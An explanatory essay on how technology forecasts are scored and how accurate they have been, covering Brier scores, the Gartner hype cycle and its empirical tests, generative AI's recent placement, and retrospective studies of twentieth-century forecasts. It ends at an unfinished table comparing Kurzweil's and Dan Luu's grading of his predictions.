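# Technology hype and forecasting accuracy: why enthusiasts and sceptics both misjudge emerging technologies

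## How a technology forecast is scored

Technology forecasting means predicting how a new technology will turn out. Firms, investors and governments act on these forecasts, and forecasters disagree widely. An enthusiast's forecast for a technology is well above the typical forecast made at the time, and a sceptic's is well below it. The labels apply to individual forecasts, so the same engineer can be an enthusiast about solar panels and a sceptic about Bitcoin.

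Two popular generalisations describe how technology forecasts go wrong. In the research firm Gartner's hype cycle, expectations of a technology rise to a peak, collapse and then recover. According to Amara's law, people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Testing either generalisation requires a way to measure forecast error, and the usual methods come from weather forecasting and the study of political judgement.

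### Four things to predict

A forecast may concern what a technology can do, how many people use it, how it affects things like wages or output, or the price of related assets, such as shares in the firms that make it or a crypto token. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate the first three. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean, roughly, a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be correct.

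In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. A forecaster who predicted that adoption and expected output to jump soon afterwards would have been right about adoption but decades too early about output. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, yet researchers found very little effect on the Danish labour market through early 2024. Sarma and colleagues note that this combination is consistent with slow integration and also with the early part of a lag like electricity's.

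Share price is an even less direct measure of the technology itself. It reflects what buyers expect the firm to earn, so shares can fall even when a technology spreads as fast as its enthusiasts predicted, if buyers expected it to spread faster.

### Probabilities and the Brier score

The easiest forecast to score is a probability attached to a yes-or-no question. Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the standard measure in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its modern form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all resolved questions, meaning those whose outcome is known. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Brier's own version ran from 0 to 2 because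 it counted "rain" and "no rain" separately.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and six occur. The squared error is 0.04 for each event that occurred and 0.64 for each that didn't. These errors total 2.80, so their average, the Brier score, is 0.28. That is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by giving every event a 50% chance.

| Forecasts for ten events, of which six occur | Brier score |
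|---|---|
| 100% for each | 0.40 |
| 80% for each | 0.28 |
| 50% for each | 0.25 |
| 60% for each | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four occur), 40% for the other five (two occur) | 0.20 |

The 80% forecasts were poorly calibrated. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, and the same holds for other probabilities. Here, only 60% of the events given an 80% chance happened. The square of that gap, 0.04, is the difference between the forecasts' Brier score of 0.28 and the 0.24 that forecasts of 60% would have scored.

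Forecasting skill also includes sorting likelier events from less likely ones. The forecaster who said 60% ten times was perfectly calibrated but had no idea which six events would occur. The one in the last row was equally well calibrated and could partly sort the events, which brought the score down to 0.20. Sorting can matter more than calibration. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057, and nearly all of the difference came from sorting.

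Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Brier remarked that someone who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

Ten events are a very small sample for judging calibration. If the events were independent, a forecaster whose 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated would still see six or fewer out of ten come true about one time in eight. Events are often not independent, though. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, expects that the pandemic affected many predictions made in 2015 on different topics. A few hundred long-range forecasts may therefore amount to far fewer separate tests.

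### Optimism and overconfidence

Forecasters are overconfident when they are more certain than their record justifies, and underconfident when they are less certain than it justifies. They are optimistic about a technology when they expect more of it than happens, and pessimistic when they expect less. The ten-event example cannot separate overconfidence from optimism, because if the events were product launches, a forecast of 80% was both too hopeful and too certain. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found the same problem in psychology, where most experiments on how people overrate their own performance had used a question format that could not distinguish people who estimated their performance too highly from people who were too certain of their estimates.

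A forecast of a quantity can separate optimism or pessimism from overconfidence if it includes a range. Suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic forecast how many people will own a new device in five years. The enthusiast's median is 12 million (the outcome is as likely to fall above it as below), with an 80% interval from 5 to 20 million. The sceptic's median is 5 million, with an 80% interval from 4 to 6 million. The outcome is 8 million. The enthusiast was too optimistic, but the range included the outcome. The sceptic's median was closer, but the range was far too narrow.

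A forecast like this is scored differently from a yes-or-no forecast because a number can be nearly right. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method. The median's score is its distance from the outcome, here 4 for the enthusiast and 3 for the sceptic. The interval's score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance of the miss. The enthusiast's interval scores 15. The sceptic's scores 22, which is 2 for width plus 20 for missing by 2 million. Lower scores are better, so the enthusiast has the better interval despite having the worse median.

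Overconfidence is measured by how often a forecaster's intervals contain the right answer over many questions. One miss does not establish it, since a well-calibrated 80% interval should miss a fifth of the time. In the experiments that Moore and Healy review, people's 90% intervals contained the right answer less than half the time. Asking the question differently changes how overconfident people are but does not make them underconfident. Statistical models can be underconfident. Bracher and colleagues looked at two models that forecast American influenza a week ahead in the 2016/17 season, and the models' 80% intervals covered 88% and 100% of the outcomes.

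An enthusiast is not necessarily an optimist, because enthusiasm is relative to other forecasts and optimism is relative to the outcome. When every forecast is too low, even the most enthusiastic one is pessimistic.

### Errors of date

A forecast can be wrong about whether a technology will arrive or only about when, and scoring it against a single deadline doesn't distinguish these errors. Suppose someone gives a technology a 70% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 95% chance by 2035, and it arrives in 2027. The first forecast has a squared error (Brier score) of 0.49, the same as if the technology had never arrived, and the second has an error of only 0.0025. Scoring both shows that the forecaster was right that the technology would arrive but expected it a little too early.

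In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked in which year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The forecasters made a large error about the date. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts in the relevant field had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Superforecasters are people with a top record in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions with short horizons.

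Forecasts for different deadlines also have to be consistent with each other. Someone who sees an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough each year should put the chance of one within ten years at about 65%. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast such chances add up. A sceptic's low figure for a distant deadline may therefore come from a compounding error rather than from doubts about the technology. A forecast that something will happen "eventually" earns no credit, because without a deadline it can't be proved wrong.

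### The naive baseline

A Brier score means little unless the reader knows how difficult the questions were. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives two examples of easy questions. Anyone can make correct forecasts by predicting that the world's population will exceed 5 billion in ten years, or be perfectly calibrated by giving coin tosses a 50% chance of heads. To account for difficulty, scorers can compare forecasts with a naive baseline, which is a forecast made on the same questions without judgement. The baseline can assume no change, extend the recent trend, or use the base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in similar cases.

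The nuclear forecasts show why this matters. Over 25 years, only 5 of the 42 questions about particular countries came out yes. Answering "no change" to every one would have scored 0.12, which looks impressive beside 0.25 but requires no knowledge. The specialists beat both "no change" and the base rate by wide margins at 10 and 25 years, even though the base rate was calculated from outcomes that nobody knew in 1988. On a second set of questions, about changes to national borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage, though both groups still beat the base rate. The groups were small (eleven nuclear specialists among 34 forecasters in 1997, four among 13 in 1988), so the result is better read as proof that long-range skill can exist than as a measure of how common it is.

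Simple baselines can be hard to beat. On the first 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either "no change" or a continued trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts did considerably better. There is weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* reports that, for economic variables that tend to return to a stable average, a simple model that predicts each year's figure only from the previous year's appears reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. For a technology that improves quickly, the trend is a more useful baseline than "no change", which is easy to beat.

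### Why famous blunders prove little

Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is feasible rely on anecdotes, with one side listing forecasts that look prescient and the other listing failures. A list of failures doesn't show how many forecasts were made in total. If a thousand perfectly calibrated experts each make ten predictions at 90% confidence, about a thousand of those predictions will fail, enough to fill a book even though the experts did nothing wrong.

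Old forecasts also tend to leave out how confident the forecaster was, which matters because being right half the time is fine for someone who claimed 50% confidence but poor for someone who claimed 90%. Many are also too vague to score. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is not, because a chess computer might meet that description, or no machine might. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

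### From short questions to long ones

A good record on questions that can be scored may not carry over to the questions people care about most. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who is well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass 90% on a named test by a given year, but poorly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a one-time event that had not occurred when they wrote in early 2026, so no forecast of its date had been scored. They also see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the field relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

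The best-known evidence of forecasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments in which most forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. Its superforecasters were roughly as good at picking the likelier side of a question about 375 days before it closed as they were at 125 days. This hints that accuracy declines slowly, but only over about a year. Over 25 years, Tetlock and colleagues found skill on one of two topics, and error grew two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. A long horizon alone therefore need not destroy accuracy. However, their questions were precise, and nobody can run the same test on vague ones.

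The 2022 tournament offers a more direct but limited check. Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Siding with the most accurate short-range forecasters therefore cannot yet settle the long-range dispute. Short-range skill may still carry over to long-range questions, but nobody can test that until the long-range answers are known.

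Long-range forecasts also have time to affect what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips, and the semiconductor industry then adopted it as the baseline for its planning. Forecasters who scored well by extrapolating Moore's law were therefore right partly because the industry was using it to set its plans.

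## The Gartner hype cycle and the tests of it

The hype cycle began with a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick in *Enterprise Systems Journal*, a small trade magazine, on how company computing departments could tell which new technologies would last. The article included a graph in which publicity for an innovation peaked well before the innovation became useful to those departments. According to David Gerard, a system administrator and blockchain critic who has written about the curve's history, Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted both the graph and the term "hype phase" from Fosdick's article. Her version appeared in 1995, in a report called *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. The company went on to publish the chart annually and then turned it into a product line. Its *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* advertises more than 130 versions for different fields.

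Neither Fosdick nor Fenn began by counting technologies. Fosdick acknowledged that he hadn't quantified his observation. Fenn based hers on watching the industry. Her Gartner colleague Mark Raskino told The Irish Times, in *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, that she would notice technologies starting to reappear a year or two after they dropped out of view. Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) quotes her later description, in which a backlash lasts "until somebody gets it right, often Apple, and then mass adoption", but this leaves out the technologies that nobody gets right.

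### The five phases

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, set out what happens at each stage.

| Phase | What happens | Products and adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger (now "innovation trigger") | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity | Laboratory prototypes, usually nothing on sale |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Start-ups crowd in, more firms take an interest, and bad press begins | Expensive first products that need a lot of customising; almost no adoption |
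| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail publicly, media interest fades, and vendors merge or close | Vendors improve their products using early feedback; adoption still very low |
| Slope of enlightenment | A wider range of firms learns where the technology is useful | Second- and third-generation products; adoption grows from under 5% to about 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption takes off | Products increasingly work out of the box; adoption passes about 30% |

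The adoption figures are shares of the technology's target audience, which may be a whole population or a handful of network operators.

The 2003 chart has visibility on the vertical axis and maturity on the horizontal one. Gartner has since changed both. In the explanation accompanying Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese-language edition of its AI chart, the vertical axis measures expectations and the horizontal axis relates them to the innovation's proven value over time. Visibility and expectations often move together, but a scandal makes a technology more visible while lowering what people expect of it.

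Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where a technology belongs on the curve. Early on they go mainly by how much hype surrounds it, because they know little else about it. Later they give more weight to performance and adoption. The curve therefore mostly tracks talk in its first rise and use in its second. In the discussion below Gerard's article, one reader makes the same complaint, and another points out that Fosdick's graph had a separate line for how effective the technology was.

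The analysts also place each technology on a curve that Gartner has already drawn. No technology can sit above or below the curve, so a single chart can't provide evidence that technologies follow it. Testing that requires tracing the same technology through the charts of successive years. Even then the heights are hard to compare, because each technology has its own scale. Linden and Fenn give the example of mesh networking, which links wireless devices directly to each other. It could be at its peak and still attract less attention than a more widely useful technology elsewhere on the curve.

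### Turning the curve into a claim

Linden and Fenn write that the hype cycle "establishes the expectation that most technologies will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. They argue that people react in the same way even as the technologies change. They say a normal technology takes five to eight years to complete the path, while a "fast-track" technology takes two to four years and a "long-fuse" one takes a decade or two.

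They also describe several exceptions. Fast-track technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including artificial intelligence, keep cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment. "Ghosts" basically work but attract too few users, and the 2003 list included video on demand. Some technologies go extinct because a competitor overtakes them, and others survive only as a feature of another product. These descriptions are sensible, but together with the main path they cover almost anything a technology could do, so no record could contradict the model if every exception counts as a variety of hype cycle.

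A fair test has to count the exceptions as misses. The claim to test is then that most technologies get a peak of attention while hardly anyone uses them, then a fall, then a recovery that ends in mainstream use. Linden and Fenn set the threshold for mainstream use at about 30% of the target audience, but they give no usable deadline for reaching it. A long-fuse technology may need twenty years, so one that has spent ten in the trough hasn't clearly failed.

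The hype cycle's prediction of a peak and a fall is much less risky than its prediction of a recovery, which distinguishes a hype cycle from a fad. Unusually high attention tends to fall back whatever caused it, so many technologies would show a peak and a fall even if nobody had ever been disillusioned with them.

### What the tests found

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own data and found inconsistencies in its reports. They therefore suggested that researchers keep the idea of hype, though not necessarily Gartner's curve, and look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within other models of how technologies develop.

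Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) after looking for a retrospective of Gartner's charts and finding nothing useful. The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had varied outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people stopped remarking on it. "Emergent computing" disappeared from public view. Speech recognition looked nearly finished but took decades longer.

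For his main analysis, Mullany examined Gartner's seventeen emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016. He concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", as quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. Many technologies vanished from the charts before completing the cycle, and Gartner was late to notice most of the important ones. The smartphone, for example, first appeared in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment. Icon Ventures' verdict on how well Gartner's predictions had held up was "Not that well".

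The Economist extended Mullany's work, combining Gartner's placements with its own calculations. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. It also estimates that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again. Cloud computing, solar power and social media spread without a general bust. Web3 (a proposed internet built on blockchains), 3D printers for the home and carbon nanotubes boomed, went bust and have not come back in any meaningful way.

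If these two estimates describe the same set of technologies, about half of that set fell into the trough, because only four in ten of those that fell in recovered, and they make up a fifth of the total. Disillusionment is therefore common but far from inevitable.

All of these tests rely on Gartner's placements, which is their main weakness. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that such "vibe-based data" makes it hard to say anything definitive. A technology that disappears from a chart may have failed, changed its name or merged with something else. Linden and Fenn give the example of machine learning and statistical regression, which merged in the 1990s to become data mining. The smartphone's late appearance is also ambiguous. Smartphones may have skipped the peak, which would be evidence against the hype cycle, or Gartner may simply have missed their peak.

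Some technologies now in the trough will recover, and the figure of six in ten will then look too high. Artificial intelligence went through slumps in the 1970s and the 1990s, and research interest in it was declining as late as 2020. But if The Economist's estimates are roughly right, only about half of all technologies would follow the full path even if every one in the trough eventually recovered, which is too few to support the claim about "most technologies".

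Some technologies do follow the curve. Investors put large sums into British railways in the nineteenth century and lost much of the money in a crash, and the railway companies then used the capital they had raised to connect the country. The internet had a similar history around 2000. Both examples mainly concern investment and share prices, which need not track visibility, the measure on Gartner's original axis. *Modeling Hype*, a simulation study, suggests one way the pattern could arise. In its model, media attention raises expectations above what a technology can currently do, while adoption funds further improvement. Preliminary runs produce an overshoot in expectations like the one in Gartner's curve. The mechanism is therefore plausible, but a simulation can't establish how often it operates, and *Modeling Hype* describes the real-world evidence as mixed.

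### The missing exit

The curve looks right to many people even though technologies rarely follow its full path. Mullany blames hindsight bias, in which people unconsciously remember their past predictions as better than they were, and survivorship bias, in which people judge a whole group by the members that lasted.

The Economist's estimates give a sense of how strong the second effect could be. If Gartner charts 100 technologies, about 50 fall into the trough and 20 of those recover. Years later, someone who uses those 20 every day remembers that they were once overhyped and then written off. The 30 that never recovered don't come to mind because nobody uses them, so it seems to this person that every technology that entered the trough came out again.

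Gartner's drawing encourages the same mistake because its line always goes back up, with no branch for technologies that fail. Gartner's 2018 guide does have a label for technologies that will be "obsolete before plateau". Gerard treats this as a late admission, though Linden and Fenn had described extinct technologies fifteen years earlier. But people usually see the curve in a presentation, without the guide.

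This makes the curve attractive to anyone whose product is doing badly. Gerard describes how advocates of Bitcoin and blockchains present each fall as a temporary dip on the way to inevitable success. He objects that the trough is the worst time to make this argument, because the excitement has gone and there isn't yet evidence that the technology works. Gartner itself published a hype cycle for blockchain in 2019.

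Treating The Economist's figure of four in ten as a base rate lets a forecaster measure the mistake. An enthusiast who is certain every technology in the trough will recover gets a Brier score of 0.60, and a sceptic who is certain none will gets 0.40. Both do worse than someone who gives each technology a 50% chance, which scores 0.25. Giving each a 40% chance is only slightly better, at 0.24. Knowing only that a technology is in the trough therefore barely helps to predict whether it will recover.

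To do better, the forecaster needs to know something about the particular technology. Fosdick's original article was about this. He advised looking for early adopters who could say from experience that a technology had worked for them, and he warned that vendors promise growth for every technology, whether or not it has a future.

### The chart as a guide to decisions

Gartner presents the hype cycle mainly as an aid to decisions. In its current explanation, it calls the chart "an objective map" that helps clients avoid adopting an innovation too early or too late, giving up on it too soon, or hanging on to it too long. It also says that some innovations "fall off along the way". On this view, the chart can be useful even if many technologies never complete the cycle, so counting how many do doesn't test its usefulness.

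This reply is partly persuasive. Linden and Fenn's central lesson is that a firm shouldn't buy a technology because it is fashionable or ignore one because it has gone out of fashion. That is good advice, but it would be just as good if technologies rose and fell at random, and it is the same at every point on the curve. A firm that follows it should judge the technology on its merits and doesn't need to know which phase Gartner's analysts have placed it in.

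Knowing a technology's phase helps only if the phase indicates what is likely to happen next, and Gartner claims that it does. Its general introduction to the hype cycle offers "a view of how a technology or application will evolve over time". Linden and Fenn expect technology planners to recommend a closer look during the trough because, they say, solid products are emerging by then. These are forecasts, and technologies' poor record of recovering from the trough counts against them, whatever the chart's purpose.

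A forecast that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if doing so costs little compared with the possible gain. Suppose a pilot project costs $100,000 and pays off only if the technology recovers. At a 40% chance of recovery, the firm should run the pilot if success would be worth more than $250,000. A firm that assumed recovery was certain would run any pilot worth more than $100,000, and would lose money on average on those worth less than $250,000. So a client can reasonably use the chart as a reminder to reconsider unfashionable technologies, as long as the odds of recovery come from another source.

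Linden and Fenn come close to saying this themselves when they call the hype cycle "a useful educational tool" and recommend that firms prioritise technologies with other methods, which rate opportunities directly against each other. The same Gartner page carries a notice that the company's publications consist of opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact". That is standard legal wording, but a technology's position on the map can fairly be called an opinion rather than an objective measurement, because analysts settle it by consensus.

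### Generative AI in the trough

Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, first appeared on Gartner's emerging-technology chart in 2020, two years before ChatGPT launched. By June 2024 it had passed the peak, according to the Gartner report quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. That August, Gartner showed it falling from the peak, as BigDATAwire reported in *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). Gartner's 2025 chart for artificial intelligence placed it in the trough. BigDATAwire (2025) linked this to the difficulties firms were having, noting that only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for AI.

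Many firms were disappointed by generative AI. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* (2025) cites figures from the data provider S&P Global showing that the share of companies that had abandoned most of their generative AI pilots rose from 17% to 42% in a year. John Lovelock, a Gartner analyst, told the magazine that many bosses were sliding into the trough.

Consumers, by contrast, were taking up the technology quickly. In the same article, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, puts ChatGPT's users at about 800 million a week, roughly a tenth of the world's population and twice as many as three months before. In Linden and Fenn's scheme, a technology leaving the trough has usually reached well under 5% of its potential market. American companies were close to that level in 2024, when 5.1% used AI to produce goods and services, according to census figures. So the placement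 described business use fairly well but consumer use very poorly. Gartner's analysts can give different applications of a technology different positions, but a headline about generative AI as a whole hides the difference.

The placement didn't reflect what the technology could do either. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while Gartner had generative AI in the trough. Firms can be disappointed with a technology that is improving quickly, because even with a better model they still have to fix their data and decide which tasks to use it for. Companies also had to worry about privacy and about a bot making a damaging mistake in their name.

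Gartner's 2026 chart for generative AI covers 30 technologies. Digital Today reported in May that none had reached the plateau of productivity, but that applications such as coding assistants, video generation and summarising tools were climbing the slope of enlightenment. Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) ranks large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as the most mature. Gartner expects virtual assistants and applications with built-in generative AI to reach the plateau soon.

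Other Gartner figures give a rough check on business use. In Gartner's 2026 survey, 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or taken what it calls an "AI-first" approach. Gartner (2026) also reports that 17% had deployed AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Both figures fall within the 5% to 30% range that Linden and Fenn associate with the slope. But the match depends heavily on what counts as adoption, since a firm whose employees all use a chatbot every day might appear in neither figure.

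Lovelock predicted in 2025 that the trough would last until the end of 2026. By May 2026 Gartner, his own firm, had placed coding assistants and several other applications on the slope, the stage after the trough, so his prediction looks too pessimistic for those products. It is hard to judge for generative AI as a whole, because its parts have moved at different speeds and Gartner's analysts decide when each one has left the trough. They base the placements on surveys and on conversations with Gartner's clients and technology suppliers, so the placements are reasonable evidence of the mood among corporate buyers.

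Some of Gartner's other forecasts will be much easier to check. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, and at least half of generative AI projects to go over budget through 2028. More than 60% of organisations told Gartner that they expect to have deployed agents within two years, so by late 2028 their expectations can be checked too.

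## Twentieth-century technology forecasts checked against what happened

Since the 1970s, several researchers have collected technology predictions from books, magazines and official reports and checked each one against what happened. The success rates they found range from 14% to 76%. The forecasts differed, but much of that range comes from the rules the researchers used to decide what counted as correct.

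### Inventions and their effects

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. This standard was generous, since it counted predictions that were still being fulfilled, and even the latest predictions had had more than 30 years to come true.

Forecasters did significantly worse on the effects of technology than on the technology itself. That is unsurprising, because a forecast of an effect usually has to be right about both the technology and its effect. If a forecaster has a 50% chance of being right that an invention will arrive and, if it does, a 60% chance of being right about its effect on society, the chance of getting both right is 30%.

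In this collection, Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. One possible reason is that people rarely publish a prediction of no change unless somebody else expects a change, so the published ones would mostly concern technologies that had a real chance of changing.

### The better record of computing

The best-known set of twentieth-century forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel to score the list.

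Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. Predictions that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant the prediction might still come true, a 4 meant it was wrong, and a 5 meant the judges wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

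This was a strict test. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail. A forecast also failed if the innovation arrived in 2001, even though it was only slightly late. The scale also mixed accuracy with impressiveness, since a 1 and a 2 differed in how impressive the forecast was, not in whether it came true.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computing and communication were correct, compared with about half or less in every other field, including health, aerospace and defence. The best-rated forecasts included "pervasive business use of computers" and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and an inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles.

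Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better than 45%. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, though they may not have meant this as a forecast, since they also said that the book did not attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. But Muehlhauser points to a second, shorter list of innovations that they called "less likely", for which they suggested odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%. They must therefore have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that. If they had given each of those an 83% chance and 45% had come true, their Brier score would have been 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance.

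Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were, so there is no contemporary baseline for how hard they were to predict. The 80% for computing could reflect unusual foresight, or the computing innovations may have been easy to predict.

Forecasts about ground warfare made three decades later show a similar divide. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects 81 forecasts, nearly all for the year 2020, from five sources of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a US Army project, a scholarly book and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists each scored the forecasts in fields they knew. A forecast earned full marks if a system of that kind had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. The scorers could also give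 partial credit.

The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. The gap between the two broad groups was statistically significant whether or not Kott and Perconti counted half-right forecasts as successes.

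The 0.76 score covers forecasts from both enthusiasts and sceptics, so it does not measure the accuracy of enthusiasts alone. The novelist put an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while the scholar predicted that no ground or air platform would have one. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research goes well" became "will be available", which made some forecasts look bolder than intended.

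A more serious limitation is that Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. A forecaster who lists only what is already in the laboratory can score well and still miss the most important weapon of the period. They call this gap "far more profound" than the difficulties of interpreting vague statements and note that it is common in studies of technology forecasts.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Albright attributes computing's good record to falling costs and steadily rising capabilities, trends that were already visible in 1967. Forecasters could extend those trends and ask what they would make possible, but they had no similar trends to extend for hibernation.

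Computing forecasts may also have done better because their wording was broader. A forecast that computers will become pervasive in business can come true in many more ways than a forecast that people will hibernate for months. None of these studies separates the effect of broad wording from how predictable computing was.

### Dates and methods

The 14% at the bottom of the range is the success rate Fye and colleagues found for technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead. For shorter horizons, the rate was 38 to 39%. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

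Kott and Perconti describe their own figure of 0.76 as far higher than this, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have robotic scouts in 2020, and the scouts entered service in 2005. Under the Army scorers' rule, the forecast earns full marks because the scouts existed by 2020. Under the 30% rule, it fails because they arrived 15 years early and the rule allows only seven and a half. The forecast would still have been useful to a general in 1995, but a manufacturer deciding when to build a factory needs the date.

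Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its time horizon and the method used to produce it had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, while methods that relied on expert opinion produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. The researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

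Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later ran a larger study for Open Philanthropy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) covered 761 forecasts from 16 documents, including Kahn and Wiener's book. All the forecasts looked at least ten years ahead, and many concerned population, energy or the economy rather than technology. The analysts applied the same 30% rule. Every forecasting method did better than uninformed guessing, and forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion.

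The analysts verified only 57% of the forecasts, partly because they ran out of time and partly because they lacked reliable information about the outcomes. The results therefore describe checkable forecasts, which tend to concern things that governments and international bodies already count.

Mullins found no difference in accuracy between forecasts for 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years, whereas the earlier study found that forecasts beyond ten years were much less accurate than shorter ones. Mullins's study had no forecasts shorter than ten years, so both results could be right if accuracy falls during the first decade and then levels off. The difference in subject matter could also explain the results, since population changes more slowly than most technologies.

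Both studies found that forecasters were as likely to date an event too late as too early. This finding does not rule out a general bias towards optimism, because it leaves out the worst cases, the events that never happened. Analysts cannot calculate how early or late those forecasts were. Suppose forecasters predict ten inventions for 2000, and three arrive in 1995, three arrive in 2005 and four never arrive. The errors for the six that arrived average zero, even though only three of the ten inventions existed by 2000.

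### A record scored at 86% and at 7%

The effect of the scoring rule is clearest where two people have scored the same forecaster. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made many predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he graded 147 of them: 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, for a rate of 86%.

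The programmer Dan Luu scored a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. Three of the predictions that both Luu and Kurzweil scored show how they could disagree so much.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil | Luu |
|---|---|---|
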